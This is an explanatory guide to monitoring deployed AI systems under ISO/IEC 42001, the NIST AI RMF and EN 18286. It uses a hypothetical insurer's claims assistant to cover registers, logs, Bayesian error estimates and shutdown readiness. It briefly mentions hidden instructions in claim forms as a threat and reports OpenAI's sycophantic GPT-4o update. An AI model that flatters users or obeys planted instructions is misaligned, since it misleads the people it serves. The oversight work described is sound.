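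ISO/IEC 42001 does not include an agreed test for whether a retrained or replaced model performs as well as the old one. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* calls this an open challenge that no widely adopted standard fully addresses, and recommends documentation and continuous monitoring in the meantime.

**Repairs and updates.** An organisation needs procedures for responding to faults, and Thamer James advises recording and testing each repair. The record should include the reason for the repair and the tests to run before anyone removes it. Such tests might have caught the bug that Anthropic's engineers exposed when they removed their workaround in August 2025. Development of the system, a critical fault or an outside demand such as a new law may lead to an update. The organisation needs to tell the people affected. For example, if the insurer changes the prompt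 to make letters shorter, it should tell the handlers so they can look for missing sentences.

**Support** covers how users report problems, how quickly someone responds, and how the organisation measures the service. It is also part of monitoring, because at the insurer a handler who notices a strange letter may be the first person to see a new fault. If the support desk closes the report after correcting that one letter, the owner of the language model row in the register never hears about it. A useful metric is the time between the first report of a fault and the component's owner learning of it.

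**Unplanned uses.** When people use a system for a purpose its designers did not intend, the organisation should consider whether that use is appropriate. To do so, it first has to detect the use. For example, handlers might begin asking the claims assistant to draft replies to complaints. Every metric in the insurer's register concerns claims, so a bad reply would affect none of them. The insurer could count requests without a claim number and read a few each month.

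**Security threats.** The organisation should identify threats specific to AI. Thamer James gives data sabotage, data theft and model breaches as examples, and recommends investigating them as information security breaches. For an insurer that buys its model, hidden instructions in a claim form are probably a more immediate threat than model theft.

**Criteria and acceptable values.** The organisation chooses its own performance criteria, metrics and acceptable values, because the standard supplies no figures. According to ISMS.online, the criteria for pre-release testing under A.6.2.4 include acceptable error rates and acceptable ranges for factors such as data quality. It makes sense to keep using these criteria in production. If the insurer released the assistant on the condition that no more than 4% of draft payments were wrong, it should have to record in the register why it uses any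 higher threshold in production.

Industry groups have begun to supply methods that the standard leaves open. In *ISO 42001*, FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links the operation and monitoring control to measures such as pinning model versions, collecting human feedback and using a model to judge outputs. An auditor cannot require any of these measures, but they are a reasonable place for a team to start.

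### Event logs, clause 9.1 and suppliers

Control A.6.2.8 requires an organisation to keep event logs at least while the system is in use. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, the life-cycle controls, including this one, leave many details undefined, so the organisation largely decides what counts as an event. The insurer should start from its register and log the data needed for each metric, even though a log of completed payments alone might meet a narrow reading of the control. The log should include blocked payments, the filter's removals and the edition of each policy document that the assistant retrieved.

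Clause 9.1, on monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation, is a requirement in the main text. An organisation cannot use the statement of applicability to opt out of it, because that statement covers only controls. The organisation must decide what to measure, choose methods that give valid results, and set times for measuring and for evaluating the results. It chooses its own frequency, as under MEASURE 2.4, but must commit to one.

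Clause 9.1 is less clear about what the organisation has to measure. It is better read as covering the results of AI systems as well as those of the management system, at least for an organisation with an AI system in use. The clause belongs to a structure that many management standards share, and its main object is the management system, so an insurer could argue that it had complied by measuring only the share of staff who have completed AI training and the share of reviews held on time. However, ISO/IEC state in a note to the definition of performance that the word covers both kinds of result, and that the context makes clear which applies. Clause 6.1.1 also requires an organisation to plan how it will evaluate the effectiveness of its actions on risk. Effectiveness, by definition, includes whether the organisation achieved the results it planned, and the insurer cannot tell from training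 records whether the filter catches personal data.

*TVS Sidekick* describes metrics that TVS SCS UK intended as a practical measure of the assistant's effectiveness and a starting point for other measures of performance and safety. Starting with effectiveness is understandable, but the later safety measures would detect most of the harms in a risk map.

The supplier controls are in A.10, which covers the allocation of responsibilities, suppliers and customers. They give the insurer a reason to record which company monitors each signal, and to negotiate the notice clause and data sharing it needs. They do not bind the supplier, which has to meet only the contract and any standard it has adopted.

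### Comparing the standard with MEASURE 2.4

NIST's crosswalk links MEASURE 2.4 to clause 9.1, B.6.2.6 and B.6.2.8. NIST worked from the final draft of the standard, but the clause numbers match the published edition. The links are loose, because NIST also connects B.6.2.6 with at least nine other AI RMF items, from retiring old systems to tracking risks that have no metric. An organisation that has carried out B.6.2.6 has therefore not necessarily carried out any one of them. The crosswalk also contains slips, such as giving B.2.2 the title "AI policy" in several places and "Customers" in another. It is useful for finding related passages but is poor evidence that two requirements are equivalent.

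| Subject | MEASURE 2.4 and its Playbook entry | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Monitoring covers the components identified in MAP | Guidance on documenting data, tools, computing and staff, with no explicit link from that list to monitoring |
| Object of monitoring | Functionality and behaviour | Performance |
| Comparison with tests before release | Suggested explicitly | Left to the organisation's choice of method |
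| Repairs, updates and support | Not covered | Minimum content of A.6.2.6 |
| Event logs | Not covered | A separate control, A.6.2.8 |
| Frequency | "Regular" | The organisation must set it |
| Outside check | None | Certification audit, if the organisation wants one |

The most important difference concerns components. NIST matches MAP 4.1, on mapping the risks of components, with ISO passages on the organisation's context, AI policy, responsible use and intended use, none of which is about an inventory of parts. NIST links the supplier guidance in B.10.3 to MAP 4.2, on controls for components, but not to MEASURE 2.4, so a team that looked up only the three passages linked to MEASURE 2.4 would miss it.

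An insurer could satisfy A.6.2.6 with a single entry for "claims assistant" and a chart of its overall error rate, but it would miss failures where the filter hides a change in the language model. It would catch these if it organised the register by mapped component, as MEASURE 2.4 implies. The ISO text adds fixed dates for measurement and evaluation, and procedures for repair. The insurer needs only one register for both documents, with an extra column for the number of the ISO control that each row supports.

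### Does a certificate show that monitoring works?

An organisation earns a certificate by documenting how it finds and deals with AI risks and passing an audit of that process, so one of its AI systems could still be dangerous, illegal or biased. This is the main objection to relying on certificates. It comes from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which says the standard for certification bodies acknowledges this limit. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) likewise separates an audit of the management system from an evaluation of the AI system itself.

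The insurer tests its filter by planting 2,000 personal details a week, and investigates if the filter misses more than 30. Suppose another insurer plants only 20 and investigates if its filter misses three or more. If both filters go from missing 1% of the details to missing 5%, the first insurer will see about 100 misses in its next test. The second has only an 8% chance of an alarm each week, so it will take about 13 weeks on average to detect the problem. Until then, at the claim volumes in this example, it would disclose someone's data about once every two months, whereas the first insurer tolerates only one disclosure every three months. Yet both companies could show an auditor a complete set of weekly results, each compared with its threshold and signed by the owner.

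Defenders of certification can reply that a good auditor would check more than the signatures. Clause 9.1 requires methods that give valid results, so the auditor can ask the second insurer how large a fault its test would detect and how soon. Many monitoring failures also start with the process. OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a risk before it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but it had no launch test for it. An auditor who compared the list of risks with the list of metrics could have found that gap without evaluating the model.

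This reply is persuasive about what an audit can achieve, but auditors have time to check only a sample of the records. If staff skipped four of the year's 52 filter tests and the auditor checks ten random weeks, the auditor has a 41% chance of missing all four. An auditor also needs to know some statistics to recognise that 20 planted details are too few.

The certificate can also be older or narrower than a customer assumes. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with an annual surveillance audit, and a supplier can replace its model several times between audits. AIQI notes that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. If the insurer's certificate covers only motor insurance, the bank learns nothing from it about household claims.

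Evidence on whether certified organisations monitor better is limited. *TVS Sidekick* describes one company's experience, so it cannot separate the effect of the standard from everything else the company did. *CEDAR-42001* proposes that auditors keep their usual finding on each requirement and add a separate judgement of the technical assurance behind it. The study applied this method retrospectively to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. This shows how the two judgements can be reported together, but the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence that the method would have given a warning beforehand. A better test would be to plant the same faults at certified and uncertified organisations and compare how long each took to find them.

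Customers can ask for an assessment of a particular system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which assessors use to examine a system's technical characteristics step by step. Such an assessment takes more work than reading a certificate, and its results go out of date when the system changes. The bank might reasonably accept the certificate as evidence that the insurer has assigned someone to do the monitoring, and ask separately for the results of the last few filter tests, including how many details staff planted.

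### The European edition and the AI Act

On 13 March 2026, CEN, the European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK, had until September to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

Adoption by CEN gave the standard a new name but no special status under EU law. The status that matters is the presumption of conformity. If a provider has followed a standard that carries this presumption, a regulator has to prove that the provider's system breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* (a page of questions and answers on standards for the AI Act) explains that the presumption applies only to harmonised standards that the Commission has referenced in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission considers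 the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

That standard is EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The Commission had asked for the quality management standard to include processes for monitoring systems after release. A provider can therefore rely on EN 18286 for the presumption within the areas it covers, but separate standards address accuracy, robustness and several other requirements.

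An organisation that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can build on that work when it turns to EN 18286. BSI, the UK's national standards body, describes the two standards as aligned, with ISO/IEC 42001 covering AI across an organisation and EN 18286 intended for companies that put high-risk systems on the EU market. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also expects a management system built on ISO/IEC 42001 to cover much of the necessary work. If the insurer becomes the provider of its own life insurance pricing system, it could keep the same register and logs but would need to check them against EN 18286 before claiming the presumption.

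## Using monitoring results to revise the risk assessment

Continuous measurement means collecting data on a system constantly or at short intervals. Continuous risk management means using those data to keep the risk assessment up to date, including the estimated likelihood and severity of each harm, the choice of controls, and the decision to accept the remaining risk. An organisation can measure continuously without updating its risk assessment. For example, the insurer's dashboard might refresh every minute while its managers rely on a year-old estimate of wrong payments. If wrong payments have since doubled, the risk is twice what the managers accepted.

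The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), a national edition identical to ISO/IEC 42001, defines monitoring as "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity". An organisation can meet that definition without using the results to revise its risk assessment. In the AI RMF, NIST states that risk management should be continuous and timely, and under GOVERN 1.5 organisations plan reviews of their risk management process and decide how often to hold them. A quick check is to compare the date of an organisation's latest monitoring reading with the date when someone last revised or reconfirmed the risk estimate.

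Continuous risk management requires a new risk estimate only at fixed review dates, or sooner if certain events occur, rather than after every reading. An estimate that changed daily would mostly reflect random variation, and no manager could approve it that often.

### One finding from alert to revised register

In its risk map, the insurer estimated that one payment in 10,000 would be wrong by more than £1,000 when it reached the customer. It tolerates up to 1.5 of these serious errors per 10,000 payments. At the end of each quarter, staff compare payments with the repairers' final invoices. This quarter they find nine serious errors in 30,000 payments, compared with the three implied by the estimate.

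1. **Alert.** The register sets an alert at six serious errors a quarter, so the claims quality manager receives one.
2. **Triage.** The manager confirms that the errors are real and asks whether they are still occurring. Six of the nine are overpayments on claims where the customer had sent a revised repair bill.
3. **Containment.** From that afternoon, handlers calculate the payment themselves on any claim with more than one bill.
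4. **Cause.** The language model had added the revised bill to the first one instead of replacing it. Handlers missed this because the total matched the bills on their screens. The other three errors have nothing in common.
5. **Corrective action.** The insurer asks customers to mark each bill as new or revised, and changes the prompt to match. Staff search earlier claims for the same error and write to the customers concerned.
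6. **Revised risk estimate.** The insurer combines the nine errors with its earlier estimate.
7. **Revised map and register.** The map now includes the assumption that the assistant can tell a revised bill from an additional one. The register gains a row to test it.

The insurer contains the problem before looking for its cause because it can protect customers without a full explanation. Clause 10.2 of the ISO standard follows the same order.

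| Step | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8.1 and 9.1: monitor controls and results | MANAGE 4.1: carry out the post-deployment monitoring plan |
| Triage | 10.2: react to the nonconformity | MANAGE 4.3: track incidents and errors |
| Containment | 10.2: control the problem and deal with its consequences | MANAGE 2.4: override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use |
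| Cause | 10.2: find the causes and look for similar cases | MANAGE 2.3: follow procedures for previously unknown risks |
| Corrective action | 10.2: act, then review whether the action worked | MANAGE 4.2 and 4.3: improve the system and inform the people affected |
| Revised risk estimate | 8.2 and 8.4: repeat the risk and impact assessments | MEASURE 4.3: document improvements or declines |
| Revised map and register | 8.3 and 9.3: update the treatment plan and report to top management | MANAGE 1.3 and 1.4: plan responses and document the remaining risk |

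The ISO clauses leave a gap between monitoring and reassessment. Under clause 8.2, an organisation repeats its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Clause 8.4, on impact assessment, covers only proposed changes. Read literally, the clauses call for a new risk assessment after a supplier's unannounced update, but not a new impact assessment. Neither clause mentions surprising monitoring results. If the assistant had mishandled revised bills since its first day, the insurer's estimate would have been wrong, but no change would have occurred to trigger a reassessment.

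Other clauses partly fill the gap. Under clause 8.3, an organisation must review its treatment of a risk and update the plan if the treatment proves ineffective. Under clause 9.3, top management considers trends in monitoring results, but only at planned intervals, which could be a year apart. Clause 10.2 applies at once, but only to a nonconformity. Exceeding the insurer's tolerance is a nonconformity if the insurer has recorded it as a limit it must meet, but an auditor has less to object to if the tolerance is only a planning figure. The insurer should therefore add its own rule that crossing any threshold in the register leads to a new assessment of that risk within a set number of days.

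The AI RMF has a similar weak point. MEASURE 4.3 covers only identifying and documenting improvements and declines that show up in field data or in consultation with the people affected, so a team could meet it by recording the nine errors and doing nothing more. NIST's crosswalk links MEASURE 4.3 to the ISO standard's general clause on management review, not to clause 8.2 on risk assessment. The MANAGE items cover acting on the results, and on one point they go further than the ISO standard. MANAGE 4.3 includes telling affected communities about incidents and errors, whereas ISO control A.8.4 covers only communication with the system's users. At the insurer, the users are arguably the handlers, so A.8.4 may not cover telling the claimants who received the wrong payments.

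### Updating the estimate of wrong payments

Nine errors in 30,000 payments is a rate of three in 10,000. Replacing the old estimate with that figure would be a mistake, because nine is a small number of errors and the insurer already had some evidence about the rate before release. Bayesian updating combines the two sources of evidence, weighting each by its strength.

The insurer needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what it believed about the error rate before production. A Gamma distribution is convenient for rates. It has a shape a and a weight b, and its mean is a/b. If staff then find k errors in n payments, and errors occur independently at a constant rate, the updated distribution is also a Gamma:

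Gamma(a, b) → Gamma(a + k, b + n)

The insurer's prior has shape 2 and a weight of 20,000 cases, which gives the mapped rate of one in 10,000. It is roughly what the insurer would believe after finding two errors in 20,000 test claims. Adding the production figures gives

(2 + 9) / (20,000 + 30,000) = 11 / 50,000, or 2.2 in 10,000

The new estimate is between the map's figure and the production figure, and it is closer to the production figure because more of the cases came from production. There is a 90% probability that the true rate is between 1.2 and 3.4 in 10,000.

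The insurer also wants the probability that the rate exceeds its tolerance of 1.5 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, 50,000 cases would contain 7.5 errors on average. For a Gamma distribution with a shape of 11, the probability is the same as the chance of ten or fewer events when the average is 7.5:

P(rate > 1.5 in 10,000) = Σ e^(−7.5) · 7.5^j / j!, for j from 0 to 10, which is about 0.86

Before release, the same calculation gave 0.20, and the insurer thought the risk was probably acceptable. It now thinks the risk is probably unacceptable.

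A probability of 0.86 that the system is outside the tolerance is enough to justify a precaution, even though it falls short of the 95% customary in statistical tests. That convention is meant to keep researchers from announcing effects that do not exist. Here, a needless precaution would take up only some handlers' time, while waiting for more data would leave customers with a system that is six times more likely to be outside the tolerance than within it.

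Comparing costs is a better guide. Suppose calculating large payments a second time costs £3,000 a month and prevents 80% of serious errors, each of which costs £2,500 to correct. With 10,000 payments a month, the check would save £2,000 a month at the mapped rate of 1 serious error in 10,000, which is less than it costs. At 2.2 in 10,000, it would save £4,400. It breaks even at 1.5 in 10,000, and calculating this break-even rate is one sensible way to set the tolerance. The real break-even rate is lower, because the insurer's accounts don't show all the harm to a customer left short of money for repairs.

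### How far the answer depends on the prior

The conclusion is sound only if the earlier estimate is given an appropriate weight. Each row below starts from the same mapped rate of one in 10,000 and adds the same nine errors.

| Weight of the prior | New estimate, per 10,000 | Probability that the rate exceeds the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cases | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 20,000 cases | 2.2 | 0.86 |
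| 100,000 cases | 1.5 | 0.42 |
| 200,000 cases | 1.3 | 0.15 |

An insurer with the heaviest prior would conclude that there was probably no problem. To justify that prior, it would need experience equivalent to 200,000 comparable payments, perhaps from using the same assistant in another branch. Tests on 20,000 old claims justify a weight of 20,000 at most, and less if the new claims differ from the old. If people simply agreed on the figure of one in 10,000 in a meeting, even a weight of 2,000 may be too high. The heaviest prior also gives less than a 1% chance of nine or more errors, which is a reason to question it.

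The insurer should record the prior's weight in the risk map before release, next to the estimate. Otherwise, anyone who does not want to act can choose a heavier prior after seeing the results. Under MAP 5.1, organisations record the likelihood of each impact, but the item does not mention recording how much evidence supports that figure.

The error count needs as much scrutiny as the prior. If a quarter of customers never send a final invoice, staff found the nine errors in 22,500 payments, not 30,000. The estimate then rises to 2.6 in 10,000 and the probability to 0.94.

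After repairing how the assistant handles revised bills, the insurer might remove those six errors from the count. This would leave five errors in 50,000 cases, or one in 10,000, and lower the probability of exceeding the tolerance to 0.13, but it assumes that the repair works perfectly and does no harm. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) lists incident responses, data updates and retraining among the points at which things can go wrong. For example, the insurer's new prompt might lead the assistant to treat a second bill for separate work as a revision and underpay the customer.

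The insurer can test the repair on old claims that include both kinds of bill, then watch new ones. Errors of this kind had been reaching customers at a rate of two in 10,000. If the repair had no effect, the next 15,000 claims would contain three such errors on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. The insurer therefore needs 15,000 claims without a repeat, or about six weeks' worth, before it lowers the estimate. Meanwhile, handlers can keep calculating these payments themselves, because the assistant's mistakes will still be visible in its drafts.

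### Choosing among the responses

Under MANAGE 1.3, an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. Transferring the insurer's risk, for instance through a contract that makes the supplier pay for errors, would protect the insurer's money but would not prevent wrong payments. The practical choices for a system in use are narrower.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
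| Tolerate | The risk is within the tolerance, or every remedy would do more harm | The errors continue |
| Repair | The team knows the cause and controls the component | The repair may introduce a new fault |
| Retrain | The cases have changed and the team has enough correct answers | The result is a new version that needs testing |
| Restrict | The fault is confined to cases that staff or software can recognise | People have to do the excluded work |
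| Roll back | The fault arrived with a recent release | The supplier may have withdrawn the old version, or it may have faults of its own |
| Retire | The risk stays too high after other responses, or the benefit has gone | The organisation needs another way to do the work |

The cause of a fault rules out some responses. Rolling back would not have helped the insurer, because the assistant had always added revised bills to earlier ones. The insurer could not retrain the model, because it belongs to the supplier. It restricted the assistant first, because that could be done in an afternoon, and then repaired the fault. This is usually the right order when a fault affects a recognisable group of cases. If nobody can say which cases are at risk, the choice is between rolling back and suspending the system.

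A named person should be responsible for any decision to tolerate a risk. Under clause 6.1.3, designated managers approve the risks that remain after treatment. Raising the tolerance does not reduce the harm, though it can be a tempting alternative to that approval. If the insurer raised its limit from 1.5 to 2.5 in 10,000, the probability of exceeding it would drop from 0.86 to 0.30, but customers would receive just as many wrong payments. There can be good reasons to revise a tolerance, such as better information about how much harm an error does, but the person responsible for the breached threshold should not approve the change.

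NIST's Playbook page *Manage* advises organisations to weigh a system's negative risks formally against its benefits, since AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. Under MANAGE 2.1, they also consider alternatives that do not use AI. An organisation can fall back on such an alternative only if it has kept it available. Without the assistant, handling 10,000 claims a month at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or the work of nearly 40 handlers. If the insurer has cut its staff since introducing the assistant, it can no longer simply turn the assistant off.

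For MANAGE 2.4, the Playbook suggestions reproduced by myctrl.tools include regularly reviewing backup systems and the incident thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, tracing how a shutdown would affect other systems, and preserving material for later investigation. The insurer could process one day's claims by hand each quarter to check whether it still can. Before turning the assistant off, the insurer should save the prompt, the index and the traces, because restarting the system may erase evidence of what went wrong.

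### Agreeing on actions before release

If a threshold has no action attached, people have to meet to decide what to do when it is crossed. By then, the insurer has paid for the assistant, reorganised its staff around it and perhaps promised savings to investors, so everyone at the meeting has a reason to find the figures inconclusive. Before release, the same people can consider what to do without knowing whom the decision will embarrass.

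The earlier calculation shows how many errors in a quarter's 30,000 payments correspond to a given level of concern, so staff don't need to do any statistics.

| Serious errors found | Probability that the rate exceeds the tolerance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.52 | Investigate within a week |
| 9 | 0.86 | Handlers calculate payments in the affected group of claims |
| 11 | 0.96 | Suspend the assistant's payment calculations |

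If the mapped rate is right, chance alone will produce six or more errors in about one quarter in twelve, which is a tolerable false alarm rate for starting an investigation. It will produce 11 or more only about three times in 10,000 quarters. The insurer should require stronger evidence for harsher actions. Staff can act as soon as the error count reaches a number in the table, even early in the quarter, because the same number of errors in fewer payments is stronger evidence. The insurer has to recalculate the table each quarter as the estimate changes.

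Fixed rules can also require the wrong action. An alert may come from a broken counter, or suspending the assistant in the week after a storm may delay urgent payments to people whose homes are uninhabitable. A named manager should be able to override the required action by giving written reasons and an expiry date for the override. Action remains the default, so staff do not have to make the case for it as they would without a rule.

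### What counts as a significant change

If the supplier updates its model every three weeks, the insurer will use about 17 versions in a year. The insurer cannot repeat the whole risk assessment for each one, but if it never treats an update as significant, its assessment in December will describe a model it stopped using in January.

The ISO standard does not define "significant", but the guidance in B.5.2 lists circumstances that can call for an impact assessment, including significant changes to a system's purpose or context, to the complexity of the technology or the level of automation, and to the sensitivity of the data. A workable test is whether a change could alter an estimate, an assumption or a control enough to change a decision.

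How much of the assessment to repeat depends on how many of its estimates a change affects, not on how much code it alters. Letting the assistant settle small claims without a handler might take one change of setting, but it removes a control on which several estimates depend, so the insurer should repeat the full risk and impact assessments first. For a new model version with the same task and permissions, the team can usually run its regression prompts and reassess only the rows in the register that depend on the model. For a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt, the regression prompts and an entry in the version log are enough. Some significant changes happen outside the system, such as a new law or the purchase of another insurer's customers.

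Small changes can add up. If each of 12 updates lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, each drop may look harmless when the team compares the new version only with the previous one, but the total loss is 3.6 points. The team should therefore also compare each new version with the one it used for the last full assessment, and repeat that assessment at least once a year even if no single change seemed to require it.

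Frequent updates also leave less production evidence about each version. In three weeks the insurer makes about 7,000 payments, which at a rate of 2.2 in 10,000 would include one or two serious errors, too few to estimate a rate for each version. If the insurer discarded its earlier results after every update, it would lose what it has learned, but if it carried them all forward, it would be assuming that the new model makes errors as often as the old one.

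As a compromise, the insurer can keep the estimate after an update but give it less weight. If it halves the weight, 11 errors in 50,000 cases become 5.5 in 25,000. The estimate is still 2.2 in 10,000, but the probability that the rate exceeds the tolerance falls from 0.86 to 0.76. This probability falls because the evidence is weaker, not because the system is safer, so the team should not relax any restriction on that basis alone. New results will also change the estimate faster. The size of the reduction is a matter of judgement, and the team could keep more than half the weight after an update that leaves the regression results unchanged.

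### How prepared organisations are to act

In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on its May workshop about managing AI incidents, covering gaps in preparedness and response. NIST's plans for future work indicate where it thinks guidance falls short. It intends to update SP 800-61, its guideline on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and who is responsible for what. The insurer would have faced those questions of coordination and responsibility if its investigation had led to the supplier's model.

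The existing guideline treats incident response as part of managing cybersecurity risk across an organisation, as NIST explains in its notice of the current revision. That approach suits an attack on the claims assistant better than a mistake by the assistant. In *AI Incident Management*, their opening slides for the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harms caused by the systems' use or failure, and planned separate guidance for each. The nine wrong payments are harms from use or failure, but Raunak and Cihon propose concentrating that guidance on national security and public safety. An insurer with a payment problem may therefore have to keep adapting guidance written for other purposes.

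Survey results suggest that many organisations could not act quickly on monitoring findings. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security and governance. When asked how fast they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said longer. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators. A fifth did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

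ISACA (2026) reports in a later article on the same poll that 12% have a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and test it regularly. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a separate ISACA survey in which 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI incident and 3% had mature, formal instructions for such an incident.

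These figures are evidence of poor preparation, but they do not measure how long a shutdown takes, because respondents gave estimates that few had tested. Some respondents who did not know may have colleagues who do. The questions also concern security incidents, and none of the published results covers how long an organisation takes to notice that its system is making mistakes.

The few documented cases suggest that companies often take longer to notice a problem than to stop it. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt about three days after it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Anthropic took a month to fix the routing fault that began in August 2025, and about seven months to find the January 2026 incident in its test records. Both companies have far more engineers and user feedback than an insurer. However, these cases may not be typical, because companies tend to publish accounts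 of their worst failures.

How much a fast shutdown matters depends on the fault. The insurer makes about 450 payments each working day. If the payment tool started paying everyone twice, an hour's delay would result in more than 50 extra payments. With the revised bills, a day's delay in halting the assistant would add only about 0.1 serious errors. The larger delay came from comparing payments with invoices only once a quarter. At the error rate staff found, the sixth error had probably occurred after about two months, so comparing invoices each week as they arrived could have brought the investigation forward by several weeks.
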